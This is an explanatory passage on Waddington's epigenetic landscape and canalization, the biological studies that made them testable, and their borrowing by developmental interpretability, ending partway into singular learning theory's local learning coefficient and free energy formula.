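# Waddington's epigenetic landscape and canalization in developmental interpretability

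## What are Waddington's landscape, canalization and developmental interpretability?

Developmental interpretability is a research programme in artificial intelligence that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its founders named it in 2023 after developmental biology, the science of how a fertilised egg becomes an animal, and its literature has since borrowed much of that field's vocabulary, including stages, milestones, differentiation and body axes. The best-known borrowed image comes from Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975), a British embryologist and geneticist who drew development as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. He called this picture the epigenetic landscape, and used the word canalization for the tendency of development to reach the same result despite variation in genes or environment.

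### Canalization

The idea came from two facts about embryos. They form a limited number of distinct tissues with very little in between, and they usually develop normally even after a mild disturbance.

Fruit-fly mutants supplied much of the evidence for distinct outcomes. In flies with one form of the gene aristopedia, the arista (a tuft on the antenna) grows into the end of a leg, with claws. Waddington (1956), in *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System*, a chapter of his textbook *Principles of Embryology*, adds that mutations that shorten ordinary legs also shorten the misplaced one, while genes that normally shape the arista no longer affect it. A gene's effect therefore depends on the path the tissue has taken, not only on where the tissue is in the body.

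Part of the evidence for buffering came from the fly's wing, where Waddington had described the abnormalities that some thirty genes can cause. A fly carries two copies of each gene, and if only one is mutant, the wing has no noticeable defect, presumably because the change stays below some threshold. He called a developmental path "canalised" when mildly disturbed development "tends to regulate back to the normal end-result". In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington extended the claim to slight abnormalities of both genes and environment, and credited natural selection with producing the effect. He had suggested in 1942 that if animals respond usefully to unusual conditions, selection might lead their descendants to develop the same character even after conditions return to normal.

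Canalization has limits that depend on timing. When experimenters heated fly pupae to just below a lethal temperature, the flies developed abnormal wings that closely resembled those of known mutants, but each abnormality appeared readily only if the heat shock came during its own sensitive period. Waddington used the term "epigenetic crises" for the unstable moments in development, when a small disturbance can have large effects on everything that follows.

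### The two drawings

The landscape is a picture of what happens between the genes and the adult body, which Waddington (1942) proposed calling the "epigenotype" in a paper of that name. He took about twenty years to settle on the image. Allen (2015), in *Compelled by the Diagram*, traces it back to a 1935 photograph of a railway yard, where wagons run down a slope and switches sort them into sidings. By 1939 Waddington had replaced the tracks with valleys. A switch shows one gene acting at one junction, whereas the sides of a valley can represent all the other genes that help keep development on course. The first illustration called an "epigenetic landscape", from 1940, showed a river. *The Activation of Genes by the Cytoplasm* (Waddington, 1956) shows several balls on a grooved slope, each with a bias that reflects conditions in its own part of the fertilised egg. The best-known version,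 from *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), has a single ball at the top.

Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, explain what each part of Waddington's 1957 drawing represents. The ball is the current state of a developing system, and the top edge of the surface is its starting state, for instance a particular set of protein concentrations in a cell. Each valley is a route of differentiation, the process by which an unspecialised cell becomes a specialised one. A fork is a developmental decision, and the bottom of each valley is a mature cell or tissue type.

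The landscape's overall slope keeps the ball moving and represents development running forward. The height and slope of the ridges represent how much disturbance the system can absorb, as Navis explains in *Epigenetic Landscape*. Neither the overall slope nor the ridge height came with a unit of measurement. Navis also describes how a signal from outside the cell can push the ball into a different valley at a fork. Embryologists call this induction, which is unrelated to the "induction circuits" of language models. The cell can respond only during a limited window. Outside that window, the valley walls return the ball to its path after a push.

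Waddington's companion drawing in the 1957 book, which gets less attention than the one with the ball, shows the same surface from underneath. Ropes connect the surface to pegs in the ground. The pegs represent genes, and the tension in the ropes represents the chemical forces that the genes exert. A harder pull makes a deeper valley. The ropes also interact with one another, so many genes jointly shape the surface. Verd and colleagues stress that valleys can shift during development, as changing genetic or environmental signals alter the pull of the ropes.

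Waddington also coined the terms "chreod" and "homeorhesis". A chreod, from Greek words for "necessary" and "route", is a canalized pathway, the line along a valley floor that a disturbed system tends to rejoin. Homeorhesis is the act of rejoining it. This differs from homeostasis, which is a return to a fixed state, as when a warm-blooded animal regains its normal body temperature after a chill. An embryo that shows homeorhesis rejoins its course further along instead of returning to the state it was in when it was disturbed.

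The word "epigenetic" has since changed meaning. In current biology, as *Sex Differences in the Epigenome* points out, it usually refers to chemical modifications of DNA or its associated histone proteins, which Waddington could not have known about when he coined the term. Waddington also warned against reading the landscape too literally. The landscape also influenced mathematics. René Thom, the French mathematician who founded catastrophe theory (a theory of how smooth causes produce sudden changes of form), wrote that Waddington's metaphor had "played a primordial role" in that theory, according to *Topology and biology* (2018). Waddington wrote prefaces to the French and English editions of Thom's *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*, and some of these ideas reached neural network research through that book.

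### How a neural network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training begins with random parameters and a measure of error, the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A token that was assigned a probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the average, while one assigned a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6.

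Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. At each step the training program takes a random batch of data, calculates the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the parameters, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss L at that setting, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Each batch gives only an estimate of the slope, so the path is noisy, and the procedure is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The loss as a function of all the parameters is the loss landscape, a surface with as many horizontal dimensions as the network has parameters. The idea of training as a descent on this surface does not depend on Waddington's landscape, though the two are easy to confuse.

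During a training run, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which are the field's closest equivalent to a series of embryos preserved at successive ages. The seed is the random number that sets the starting parameters and, often, the order of the data. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds follow different paths, so researchers can train with several seeds and compare the runs to learn which events in training are regular and which are accidents.

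Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers that contain attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and carries information forward from those with high weight. After training, different heads have different functions. One may attend to the token just before the current one, while another finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and carries forward whatever followed it. The heads in a layer begin as interchangeable sets of random numbers and develop these functions during training, without anyone assigning them.

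### The founding of developmental interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a neural network performs. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of those computations. Researchers usually study networks that are already trained. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (July 2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed following the structure as it forms during training. Their post grew out of a meeting between researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and researchers in singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

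Hoogland and colleagues planned to use the phase transition as their unit of analysis. In SLT, this is a sudden shift in the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings, from one kind of configuration to another as data accumulate. They hoped that most of a network's internal structure forms in such shifts. Researchers could then study each piece as it appeared, find the parameters it involved, and work out how it fit with the existing structure. The accumulated record would explain the final network. They compared this approach to a result in logic that lets a program be identified with a transcript of its own construction.

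*Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) listed detecting and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among its aims, and the founding post described developers stopping a training run when they saw such a change begin. In a comment, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he thought the case was stronger than the post had made it. He argued that an observer can extrapolate behaviour between transitions, when it changes slowly, but not at a transition. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post later, was less sure that phase transitions should be central and would have focused instead on how networks generalise to new data.

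Naomi Saphra had already urged researchers to repeat their analyses at several points in training, and the post credited her. It added the mathematics of SLT and the parallel with biology. Developmental biologists explain a living organism by analysing the key steps from the embryo onwards, and the post proposed to treat a trained network the same way. It also used biology to argue for expecting general laws. Every mouse is unique, but the organs of all mice fit together in the same way and do the same work, and there could be no science of mice without that regularity. Interpretability needs a similar regularity across networks. A footnote acknowledged a debt to Thom, whose programme the post called "inspiring (if controversial)".

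The post's authors acknowledged that physics defines no phase transition for an individual particle, and that a single SGD run is the path of a single point. They could therefore only conjecture that the sudden changes seen in training are mostly transitions in SLT's sense, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both the changes and the transitions. They also listed ways the whole agenda could fail. Transitions might account for too little of the important structure, or happen so constantly that identifying them simplifies nothing. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to add up to an account of the whole.

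### The borrowings and what they have to do

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes developmental interpretability, from outside the programme, as a search for first-principles theories that predict how networks learn. By that standard, a biological term must name something measurable in a network, rule out some possible result, and add something to an ordinary account of gradient descent. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. For example, "training rolls downhill" names a measurable quantity, the loss, and a run in which the loss only rose would refute it. But the phrase adds nothing to the ordinary account, because gradient descent lowers the loss by construction.

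The most obvious borrowing is the landscape itself. In February 2024, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) opened with Waddington's picture and asked whether neural networks have an analogue. In a talk that month, *Probing the Developmental Landscape of Neural Networks*, Hoogland (2024) described geometric structures that guide a network from a "pluripotent" state (in embryology, that of a cell that can still become many types) to a "differentiated" one. If this is right, the geometry near a network's current parameters should contain information about the course of training that the slope of the loss does not. Something in that geometry should also correspond to valleys and forks.

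The same paper introduced stages and milestones, dividing training at the plateaus of a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. This division would fail if its boundaries coincided with no independently measured change in what the network does or how it does it. A more mundane possibility is that networks learn common patterns before rare ones because learning them reduces the loss more, which would produce an order of events without real boundaries between them.

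*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "differentiation" to attention heads. In embryology, the term means the formation of a small number of recognisable types that recur in each individual. Showing that heads become different is not enough to establish this, because heads that start from different random weights will end up different under almost any training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extends the analogy to a whole body plan, with a front-to-back axis and a structure named the "spacing fin". For this analogy to hold, the axis must be a property of the network rather than an artefact of the plotting method.

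Developmental interpretability borrows canalization less explicitly than Waddington's other ideas. The word is a keyword of *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (2023), a study of a simple kind of memory network from outside the programme. Inside the programme, the nearest idea is universality, as in the argument about mice or the report in *Embryology of a Language Model* that different seeds develop along very similar lines. Agreement between seeds is only part of what Waddington meant. Testing for homeorhesis, the return to a developmental path after a disturbance, requires disturbing a run partway through and comparing it with an otherwise identical run that was left alone. If the disturbed network reaches the same loss by a different route and with different internal structure, it has not rejoined its path. Waddington attributed the buffering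 against disturbance to natural selection over many generations. A training run has no such ancestry, unless one counts the years in which engineers kept the designs that trained reliably and dropped the rest.

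## How did biologists make the landscape and canalization testable?

Waddington's drawing could accommodate almost any finding. Embryologists could add a valley for a new cell type, or draw steeper walls if a tissue was harder to divert than expected. This looseness mattered little for Waddington's purpose. According to *A "poly-matter network" conception of biological inheritance*, he cared less about which signal triggers a change than about why cells can respond to signals in several ways, and he thought that genes shape a cell's options without settling the outcome in advance. But to test the picture, biologists had to define the height of the surface and work out what makes the surface change.

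### A valley as the minimum of a potential

*Theory of cell fate* gives the usual translation into mathematics. The state of a cell is a point x, in the simplest case a single number such as the concentration of one protein. The height of the landscape is a function V(x), called a potential, and the state moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope:

dx/dt = −dV/dx

The equation has no momentum term, so the ball stops where the ground is flat instead of rolling on. A minimum of V is an attractor, a state to which the system returns from anywhere nearby, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. A cell type is then an attractor, and a ridge is the boundary between two basins. Waddington's ball rolls forward along a valley as the embryo ages, but x measures only the position across the valley, so the equation represents ageing as a slow change in the shape of V.

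Thom's catastrophe theory classifies those changes of shape. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's stable states as a controlling quantity passes a critical value, for instance when a minimum appears or vanishes. Thom showed that if only a few quantities control the potential, a suitable change of variables turns any typical bifurcation into one of a short list of polynomials in one or two variables. The system contracts in every other direction, so two numbers might be enough to describe a cell's choice between two fates, even if the cell has thousands of active genes.

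One polynomial on Thom's list is enough to show both a forking valley and a vanishing one:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

Here a and b stand for conditions outside the cell's control, such as the concentrations of two signals. The landscape is flat where x³ − ax − b = 0.

Suppose first that b is zero. When a is below 0, there is one valley, with its floor at x = 0. As a rises to 0, the floor flattens and the potential becomes x⁴/4. The minimum is still there, but a displaced ball returns to it very slowly. The ball takes about 2 units of time to get from x = 1 to x = 0.1 when a = −1, and about 50 when a = 0. This effect, called critical slowing down, is a possible warning of a bifurcation. *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis* reports it in a plant's switch to flowering. By the time a reaches 1, the valley has split in two, as in Waddington's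 picture, with floors at x = +1 and x = −1 and a ridge between them at x = 0, a quarter of a unit higher.

If a stays at 1 and the ball starts in the left valley, raising b tilts the ground to the right. The left-hand floor and the ridge move towards each other, meet at about x = −0.58 when b reaches about 0.385, and disappear beyond that value. This is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The ball then rolls to the only remaining minimum, near x = 1.15. Setting b back to zero restores the left valley but leaves the ball on the right. The ball returns to the left only if b falls below −0.385. Two cells in identical conditions can therefore be in different states because they have different histories.

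A valley splits beneath the ball only if b is exactly zero, which in a real tissue would require some symmetry between the two fates. If b is instead fixed at 0.05, a slight tilt, and a again rises from below zero, the ball's valley drifts smoothly to the right without dividing. When a reaches about 0.26, a second, empty valley opens some distance to the left. Without symmetry between the fates, the mathematics implies that cells should change fate because a valley disappears, or because random fluctuations carry them over a ridge.

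In *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, Ferrell (2012) compared Waddington's picture of a valley splitting in two with models of two kinds of cell decision. The picture fails for induction, where an outside signal gives a cell a new fate, because the cell commits when its old valley disappears through a fold. It fits better for lateral inhibition, where initially equal cells compete and those that get ahead suppress their neighbours. Because the cells start out equal, the landscape is symmetrical and one valley does split in two. Biologists can test the difference by removing the signal. A cell that has passed a fold stays in its new state, while two valleys that formed by a symmetrical split can merge again.

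### Fitting a landscape to stem cells

A real cell has many variables, and with more than one variable the lowest crossing point on a ridge is a saddle, like a mountain pass. Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, showed that a height function alone does not determine where a cell goes after it crosses a pass. They therefore wrote the motion as

dxᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ gⁱʲ ∂f/∂xⱼ

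where f is the height and the numbers gⁱʲ come from a metric, a rule for measuring distance that can vary from place to place. The metric turns and stretches the downhill direction at each point until it matches the direction in which the system really moves.

With this addition, the landscape can also change through a flip, which Thom's classification does not include. In a flip, every valley remains, but the path down from a pass switches from one valley to another. Rand and colleagues used folds and flips to enumerate the ways a cell can choose among three states when two quantities control the choice. They also defined canalization geometrically, as the convergence of trajectories from different starting places onto the few paths that lead down from the passes. They took this to be what Waddington meant.

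In *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* (2022), Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues fitted such a landscape to mouse embryonic stem cells. In a dish, these cells first come to resemble the epiblast, the layer of the early embryo that forms the body. An epiblast cell can become either a neural cell of the front of the body or a caudal cell, found at the growing tail end. Caudal cells then become either precursors of the spinal cord or mesoderm, which forms muscle and bone. Two signals, WNT and FGF, steer these choices, and the researchers controlled both by adding and removing chemicals on a schedule.

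They used 23 schedules in all and measured marker proteins in individual cells at seven time points for each. A clustering program sorted the cells into types, and each type became a candidate attractor. Because the method does not follow any single cell over time, the model had to match the proportion of cells of each type at each time point.

The way cells left each state suggested the shape of the landscape. Epiblast cells all left in the same direction under a given signal, as they would if a fold bifurcation had destroyed their valley on one side. Caudal cells left gradually for both fates, and more became mesoderm the longer the WNT signal lasted. This suggested that they escaped at random from a shallow valley, along a path that could flip between two destinations. Sáez and colleagues joined two landscapes, one of each kind, at the caudal state. They simulated the combined model with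 many settings of its 20 adjustable parameters and kept those whose output resembled the data from seven schedules, which comprised 343 measured proportions. They held back another 196 proportions from four other schedules.

The model predicted cell behaviour well for the schedules left out of the fitting data. When the WNT signal lasted only 12 hours, many cells that had started to become caudal became epiblast cells again. The simulated cells did the same, although the fitting data contained no example of cells returning to that state.

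The model then failed a harder test, an experiment the researchers had used it to design. Cells received 12 hours of WNT signal followed by brief interruptions. For two interruptions of three hours each, the model predicted that by day 5 about half the cells would be front neural cells and almost none would still be caudal. Instead, few cells became front neural cells and many stayed caudal. The fit had made the caudal valley too shallow, so Sáez and colleagues refitted the model with the new data included. They then varied the strength of the WNT signal. At half the full dose, the model's forecast for the share of spinal-cord precursors was off by 40 per cent, so they replaced its straight-line response to dose with an S-shaped one.

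The stronger evidence for the refitted landscape comes from two further experiments, since matching the data that prompted the refit does not count as prediction. The landscape implied that cells already committed to a front neural fate would keep it if they received WNT and FGF late, because no available signal removed that valley, and the cells did keep it. It also implied that blocking FGF after withdrawing WNT would destabilise the caudal state and push cells towards the spinal cord. The cells responded this way, although no data used to build the model included that combination.

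Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, extended the method to the lower half of the developing spinal cord, where a protein called Sonic Hedgehog spreads from below and helps determine which type of precursor each cell becomes. They started from the gene activity of about 40,000 mouse cells at ten time points, then measured marker proteins at four doses of a drug that imitates Sonic Hedgehog. They found a shape that Waddington never drew, in which two routes that had separated early led back to the same cell type, called p3.

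The fitted model predicted that if the signal came late, with cells spending a day without the drug before receiving the full dose, most would miss the direct route to p3 and become precursors of motor neurons instead. Most cells did so when this was tested. The model also implied that some of these cells would later reach p3 by the longer route, and by day 7 p3 cells had appeared even though the direct route had stayed almost empty.

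The model's prediction for the reverse experiment was wrong. Fontaine and colleagues gave the full dose for a day and then removed it. They expected the landscape to revert at once and trap many cells in the states typical of low signal, but almost no cells were in those states. When the team refitted the model to the result, the landscape after withdrawal was the same as under a constant full dose, so the cells had kept the effect of the signal after it was removed. The team had mistakenly assumed that the landscape follows the drug immediately, which the model's geometry did not require. A fitted landscape needs a rule for how signals change its shape. In both studies, most of the corrections were to that rule or to the depth of a valley, and the overall arrangement of valleys stayed the same.

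That arrangement may be harder to refute than the forecasts. *TrajectoryGeometry suggests cell fate decisions can involve branches rather than bifurcations* proposes that some cells follow a default path, with an alternative branching off along an extended stretch of it. The paper says the flip landscape can accommodate this. A modeller who can use folds, flips and shallow valleys can probably draw some landscape that fits most sets of final proportions. The experiments in which researchers changed the signals partway through were a much harder test.

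### When there is no potential

The oldest mathematical objection to the landscape is that most systems do not move downhill on any height function. If a single height function V governs two quantities x and y, then the effect of y on the rate of change of x must equal the effect of x on the rate of change of y, because both are the same second derivative of V. Gene interactions need not follow this rule. In a common circuit, one protein activates a second, which represses the first, so the two effects have opposite signs. *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023) describes one popular remedy, which is to split the motion into a downhill part and a remainder, then ignore the remainder.

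How much this approximation loses depends on the system. *Climbing Escher's stairs* applied one of this kind to a pair of genes that repress each other with unequal strength, which is enough to break the rule. The resulting landscape had two wells in the right places, though it was not exact everywhere.

Rand and colleagues have a more general answer. The metric in their equation can turn a downhill direction into the direction the system actually moves, even for an activator and its repressor. The result covers systems that settle down and keep the same qualitative behaviour under small changes to their equations. It excludes chaos, and their treatment also leaves out permanent oscillations. The system must also be adjusted near its resting states, because it can spiral into them and a pure descent cannot. The adjusted system leads to the same fates but may not reproduce the timing.

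Noise can also push a ball over the ridge between valleys. In the worked example with a = 1 and b = 0, suppose random kicks have the same average strength D everywhere. The typical wait before a ball crosses the ridge then grows roughly as exp(ΔV/D), where ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. With ΔV = 0.25, halving D from 0.05 to 0.025 makes the wait about 150 times longer. The depth of a valley therefore has a measurable effect on how quickly cells escape, and the slow leak of caudal cells in the stem-cell experiments is the kind of evidence that can reveal that depth.

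Real gene expression is usually noisier in some states than in others, which breaks the link between depth and waiting time. A cell may spend most of its time away from the valley floor because the noise at the floor is strong. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) shows that changing the variables does not generally help, because a change that makes the noise uniform can stop the motion from being downhill. The paper recommends keeping the attractors, dropping the height and modelling the direction of motion at each point, which it calls "Waddington's vector field".

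This objection weakens the landscape as a picture of development more than it weakens the model's predictions. Fontaine and colleagues already let the noise differ between regions of their model, and they made their predictions by simulating the equations of motion. None of those predictions required the height of the surface to determine how often cells visit each state. The experiments support a set of attractors, the paths between them and the signals that change both.

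### Selecting for a hidden trait

Canalization is also difficult to measure because low variation can have other causes. If every fly in a bottle looks alike, their development may be well buffered, or they may have similar genes and live at the same temperature. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* adopts a definition that separates these explanations, in which canalization is low variation because disturbances have small effects, not because they are rare. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* adds that the spread of a trait must shrink without a shift in its average. A test therefore has to apply a known disturbance, or remove a suspected buffer, and measure the spread.

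Waddington's best-known experiment, published in 1953, studied the crossvein, a short vein that crosses the fly's wing. He heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours, a little under a day after they formed. The crossvein was broken or missing in about 40 per cent of the adults. He then bred one line from the affected flies and another from the unaffected ones, and repeated the heating and selection in each generation.

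The proportion of responders rose in the first line and fell in the second. By the fourteenth generation, a few flies in the first line lacked the crossvein without having been heated. Breeding from these produced stocks in which most flies lacked it at ordinary temperatures. Waddington called this genetic assimilation, because a character that first appeared as a response to the environment had become inherited. Selection among ordinary gene variants could explain the change. A similar experiment exposed embryos to ether to induce bithorax, a transformation of part of the thorax, and ended with flies that showed it without ether.

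These results are good evidence that the original stock already contained hidden genetic variation, meaning variants that could affect the crossvein but had no visible effect in unheated flies. Waddington also held that selection had stabilised development around the new outcome, in effect creating a new valley in the landscape. A simpler explanation is that the vein forms whenever some quantity exceeds a threshold, and heat lowers that quantity. Selection would then accumulate variants that lower it further, until some flies fell below the threshold without any heat. The threshold would hide the variation, but nothing would have evolved in order to hide it. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from Waddington's.

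In 1998, Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist found a candidate for the buffer, a protein called Hsp90. It is a chaperone, which means it helps other proteins hold their working shape, including many that carry signals during development. Rutherford and Lindquist studied flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene. One or two flies in a hundred had some abnormality, which could affect almost any part of the adult body, including the eyes, wings and legs. The type of abnormality depended on the strain, as it would if each strain had its own hidden genetic variants. A drug that blocks Hsp90 had similar effects on flies with normal copies of the gene.

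Rutherford and Lindquist then bred from the abnormal flies, as Waddington had. The abnormalities became much more common within a few generations and persisted in flies whose Hsp90 was working normally again. This improved on the crossvein experiment because the disturbance acted on an identified protein. They concluded that Hsp90 works as a "capacitor" for evolution, storing variation in normal times and releasing it under stress.

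Hsp90's role as a buffer is well supported, but whether it evolved for that role is less certain. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* points out that a gene variant can destabilise development even if the normal version did not evolve to stabilise it, just as a loose wheel nut can make a car swerve even though wheel nuts are not there to steer it. The paper also contrasts explanations based on special buffering genes with those in which stability comes from how the whole gene network is connected.

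### How the fly embryo reduces variation

Biologists could observe variation shrinking in the fly embryo. Early in development, a protein called Bicoid is concentrated at the head end and becomes scarcer towards the tail. It helps switch on the gap genes, each active in one or more broad bands that prepare the division of the body into segments. Bicoid levels differ from embryo to embryo. If those levels alone determined where the gap genes are active, the bands should vary just as much.

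To study this, Manu, Surkova and colleagues measured protein levels along the embryo and used a mathematical model of the gap genes, in *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (2009) and a companion paper. Early on, the positions of the bands varied considerably between embryos. By the time the embryo began to fold, their borders varied by only about 1 per cent of its length, less than Bicoid did. Given realistic variation in Bicoid, the model produced the same narrowing.

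They traced the narrowing to the way the gap genes regulate one another. In the front part of the modelled region, each nucleus moves towards a point attractor, and a moderate change in Bicoid leaves it in the same basin, so different starting levels lead to nearly the same final state. Further back, trajectories first converge on a curve and then travel along it while the bands shift towards the head. This is close to homeorhesis, and few experiments have come as near to measuring it.

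The explanation also implied that embryos without some of these interactions should vary more, and embryos with mutations in two gap genes, *Krüppel* and *knirps*, did vary more. This is evidence against an undiscovered second gradient supplying the precision, since such a gradient should have kept working in the mutants.

*A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* later revised the description of the rear of the embryo, finding that the genes there behave like an oscillation that dies away, which gives their activity a regular order in time. The narrowing is unaffected, but the path curls towards its end, so a ball rolling straight down a valley is a poor picture of it.

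### Canalization without selection for an optimum

The selection that Waddington credited with building canalization favours individuals close to the best form. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, tested whether that kind of selection is necessary, using simulated gene networks. Each individual had ten genes and a table of numbers wᵢⱼ that gave the effect of gene j on gene i. Development repeated one rule:

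sᵢ(t+1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

Here sᵢ is the activity of gene i, and f is an S-shaped function that keeps each activity between −1 and +1. If the activities settled within 100 steps, the settled pattern was the individual's adult form; otherwise, the individual died.

A population of 500 identical individuals then bred for 400 generations, with occasional random changes to their tables. To measure canalization, Siegal and Bergman changed one entry in an individual's table and recorded how much the adult form changed. They did this ten times for each individual.

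Under strong selection for a particular adult form, sensitivity to mutation fell quickly, as Waddington would have expected. It fell about as fast under weaker selection. It still fell when Siegal and Bergman removed that selection and let any stable form survive, even though the adult forms now drifted far from where they had started. One kind of selection remained, because parents whose offspring often failed to reach a stable form left fewer descendants. Canalization still evolved when the researchers removed this too, by letting each pair keep trying until it produced a stable offspring.

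Densely connected networks changed the most. In networks with three quarters of the possible connections, development could still reach a stable state after 73 per cent of mutations at the start, and after 95 per cent of mutations 400 generations later. Networks with fewer connections ended up more sensitive to mutation. The dense networks were not especially robust at the start, so complexity alone did not make them robust. Their robustness appeared after many generations in which unstable individuals died.

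The simulation always discarded networks that failed to settle, and this form of selection produced the canalization. The result therefore refutes only the assumption that a robust trait must have a history of selection for that particular trait. Siegal and Bergman argued that biologists should stop treating such selection as the default explanation, and warned against inferring a purpose for Hsp90 from what happens when it fails. Their evidence comes from a model with ten genes and an unchanging environment, and they acknowledged that studies of real networks would have to confirm it.

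### What the successful tests required

Both ideas became testable once biologists could measure a state, disturb it in a controlled way and forecast data they did not yet have. Waddington could measure a wing vein and disturb its development in a heated chamber, but he could not predict how many generations assimilation would take. The stem-cell and spinal-cord studies met all three conditions. Their failed forecasts are part of the reason to take the method seriously, because a drawing of valleys could not have predicted, even wrongly, what two three-hour interruptions would do. For canalization, work on the fly embryo came closest, because researchers could measure the spread at the start and at the end, and could use their explanation to identify genes whose loss should widen it.

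## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and why would learning go in stages?

A checkpoint records a network's state exactly, which no biologist can do for a cell. But the state is a list of millions of numbers, and the loss measures only how well the network predicts. Two networks can have the same loss even if one has memorised its training data and the other has learned a general rule. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is meant to distinguish such networks by the shape of the loss landscape around each checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory, which also gives a reason to expect learning to happen in jumps.

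### The volume of low-loss parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the quantity by volume. Take a minimum w* of the loss and a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe showed that it does so according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

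Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. With m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, as in a valley about to split at a bifurcation, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. With two parameters and a loss of x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Here x² and y² each contribute 1/2, and the contributions add because the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters.

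The loss x²y² is closer to what happens in a neural network. If a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to x²y². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region is a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the region's area is approximately 4√ε(1 + ½ ln 1/ε). The power of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithm gives m = 2.

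| Loss | λ | m | Volume at ε = 0.01 | Volume at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |

The LLC of w⁴ at its minimum is 1/4. Counting half a point for each parameter that affects the loss gives 1/2, because any movement of w raises the loss. Counting only parameters with nonzero curvature gives 0, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, just as it is for a parameter with no effect. Curvature at the origin also can't distinguish x²y² from x²y⁴, since every second derivative of both functions is zero there, although the LLC is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

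Curvature can also differ where the LLC is the same. The low-loss region of 100w² is ten times narrower than that of w², but both shrink at the same rate as the loss threshold falls. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the later version of their *Developmental Landscape* paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged. This is useful because in many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature without changing any output.

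For more complicated losses, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which the loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) and so on. The change of coordinates also stretches volume, by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂) and so on. The LLC is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that share it. The loss x²y² is already a product, and both its ratios are 1/2. For x² + y², setting x = u and y = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and stretches volume by |u|, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that such coordinates exist for any loss that power series can describe. Finding them for a realistic network is infeasible, so researchers have to estimate the LLC.

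### Watanabe's free energy formula

The LLC matters in learning theory because it helps determine what a Bayesian learner believes. Such a learner starts with a prior φ, a spread of probability over all parameter settings. After n samples of data, it gives each setting w a probability proportional to φ(w)exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those samples. This is the posterior. To find how much of it lies in a region W, add up the contributions and take the negative logarithm:

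Fₙ(W) = −ln ∫_W exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

This is the free energy of the region. A lower value means more probability, and a difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions and for large n,

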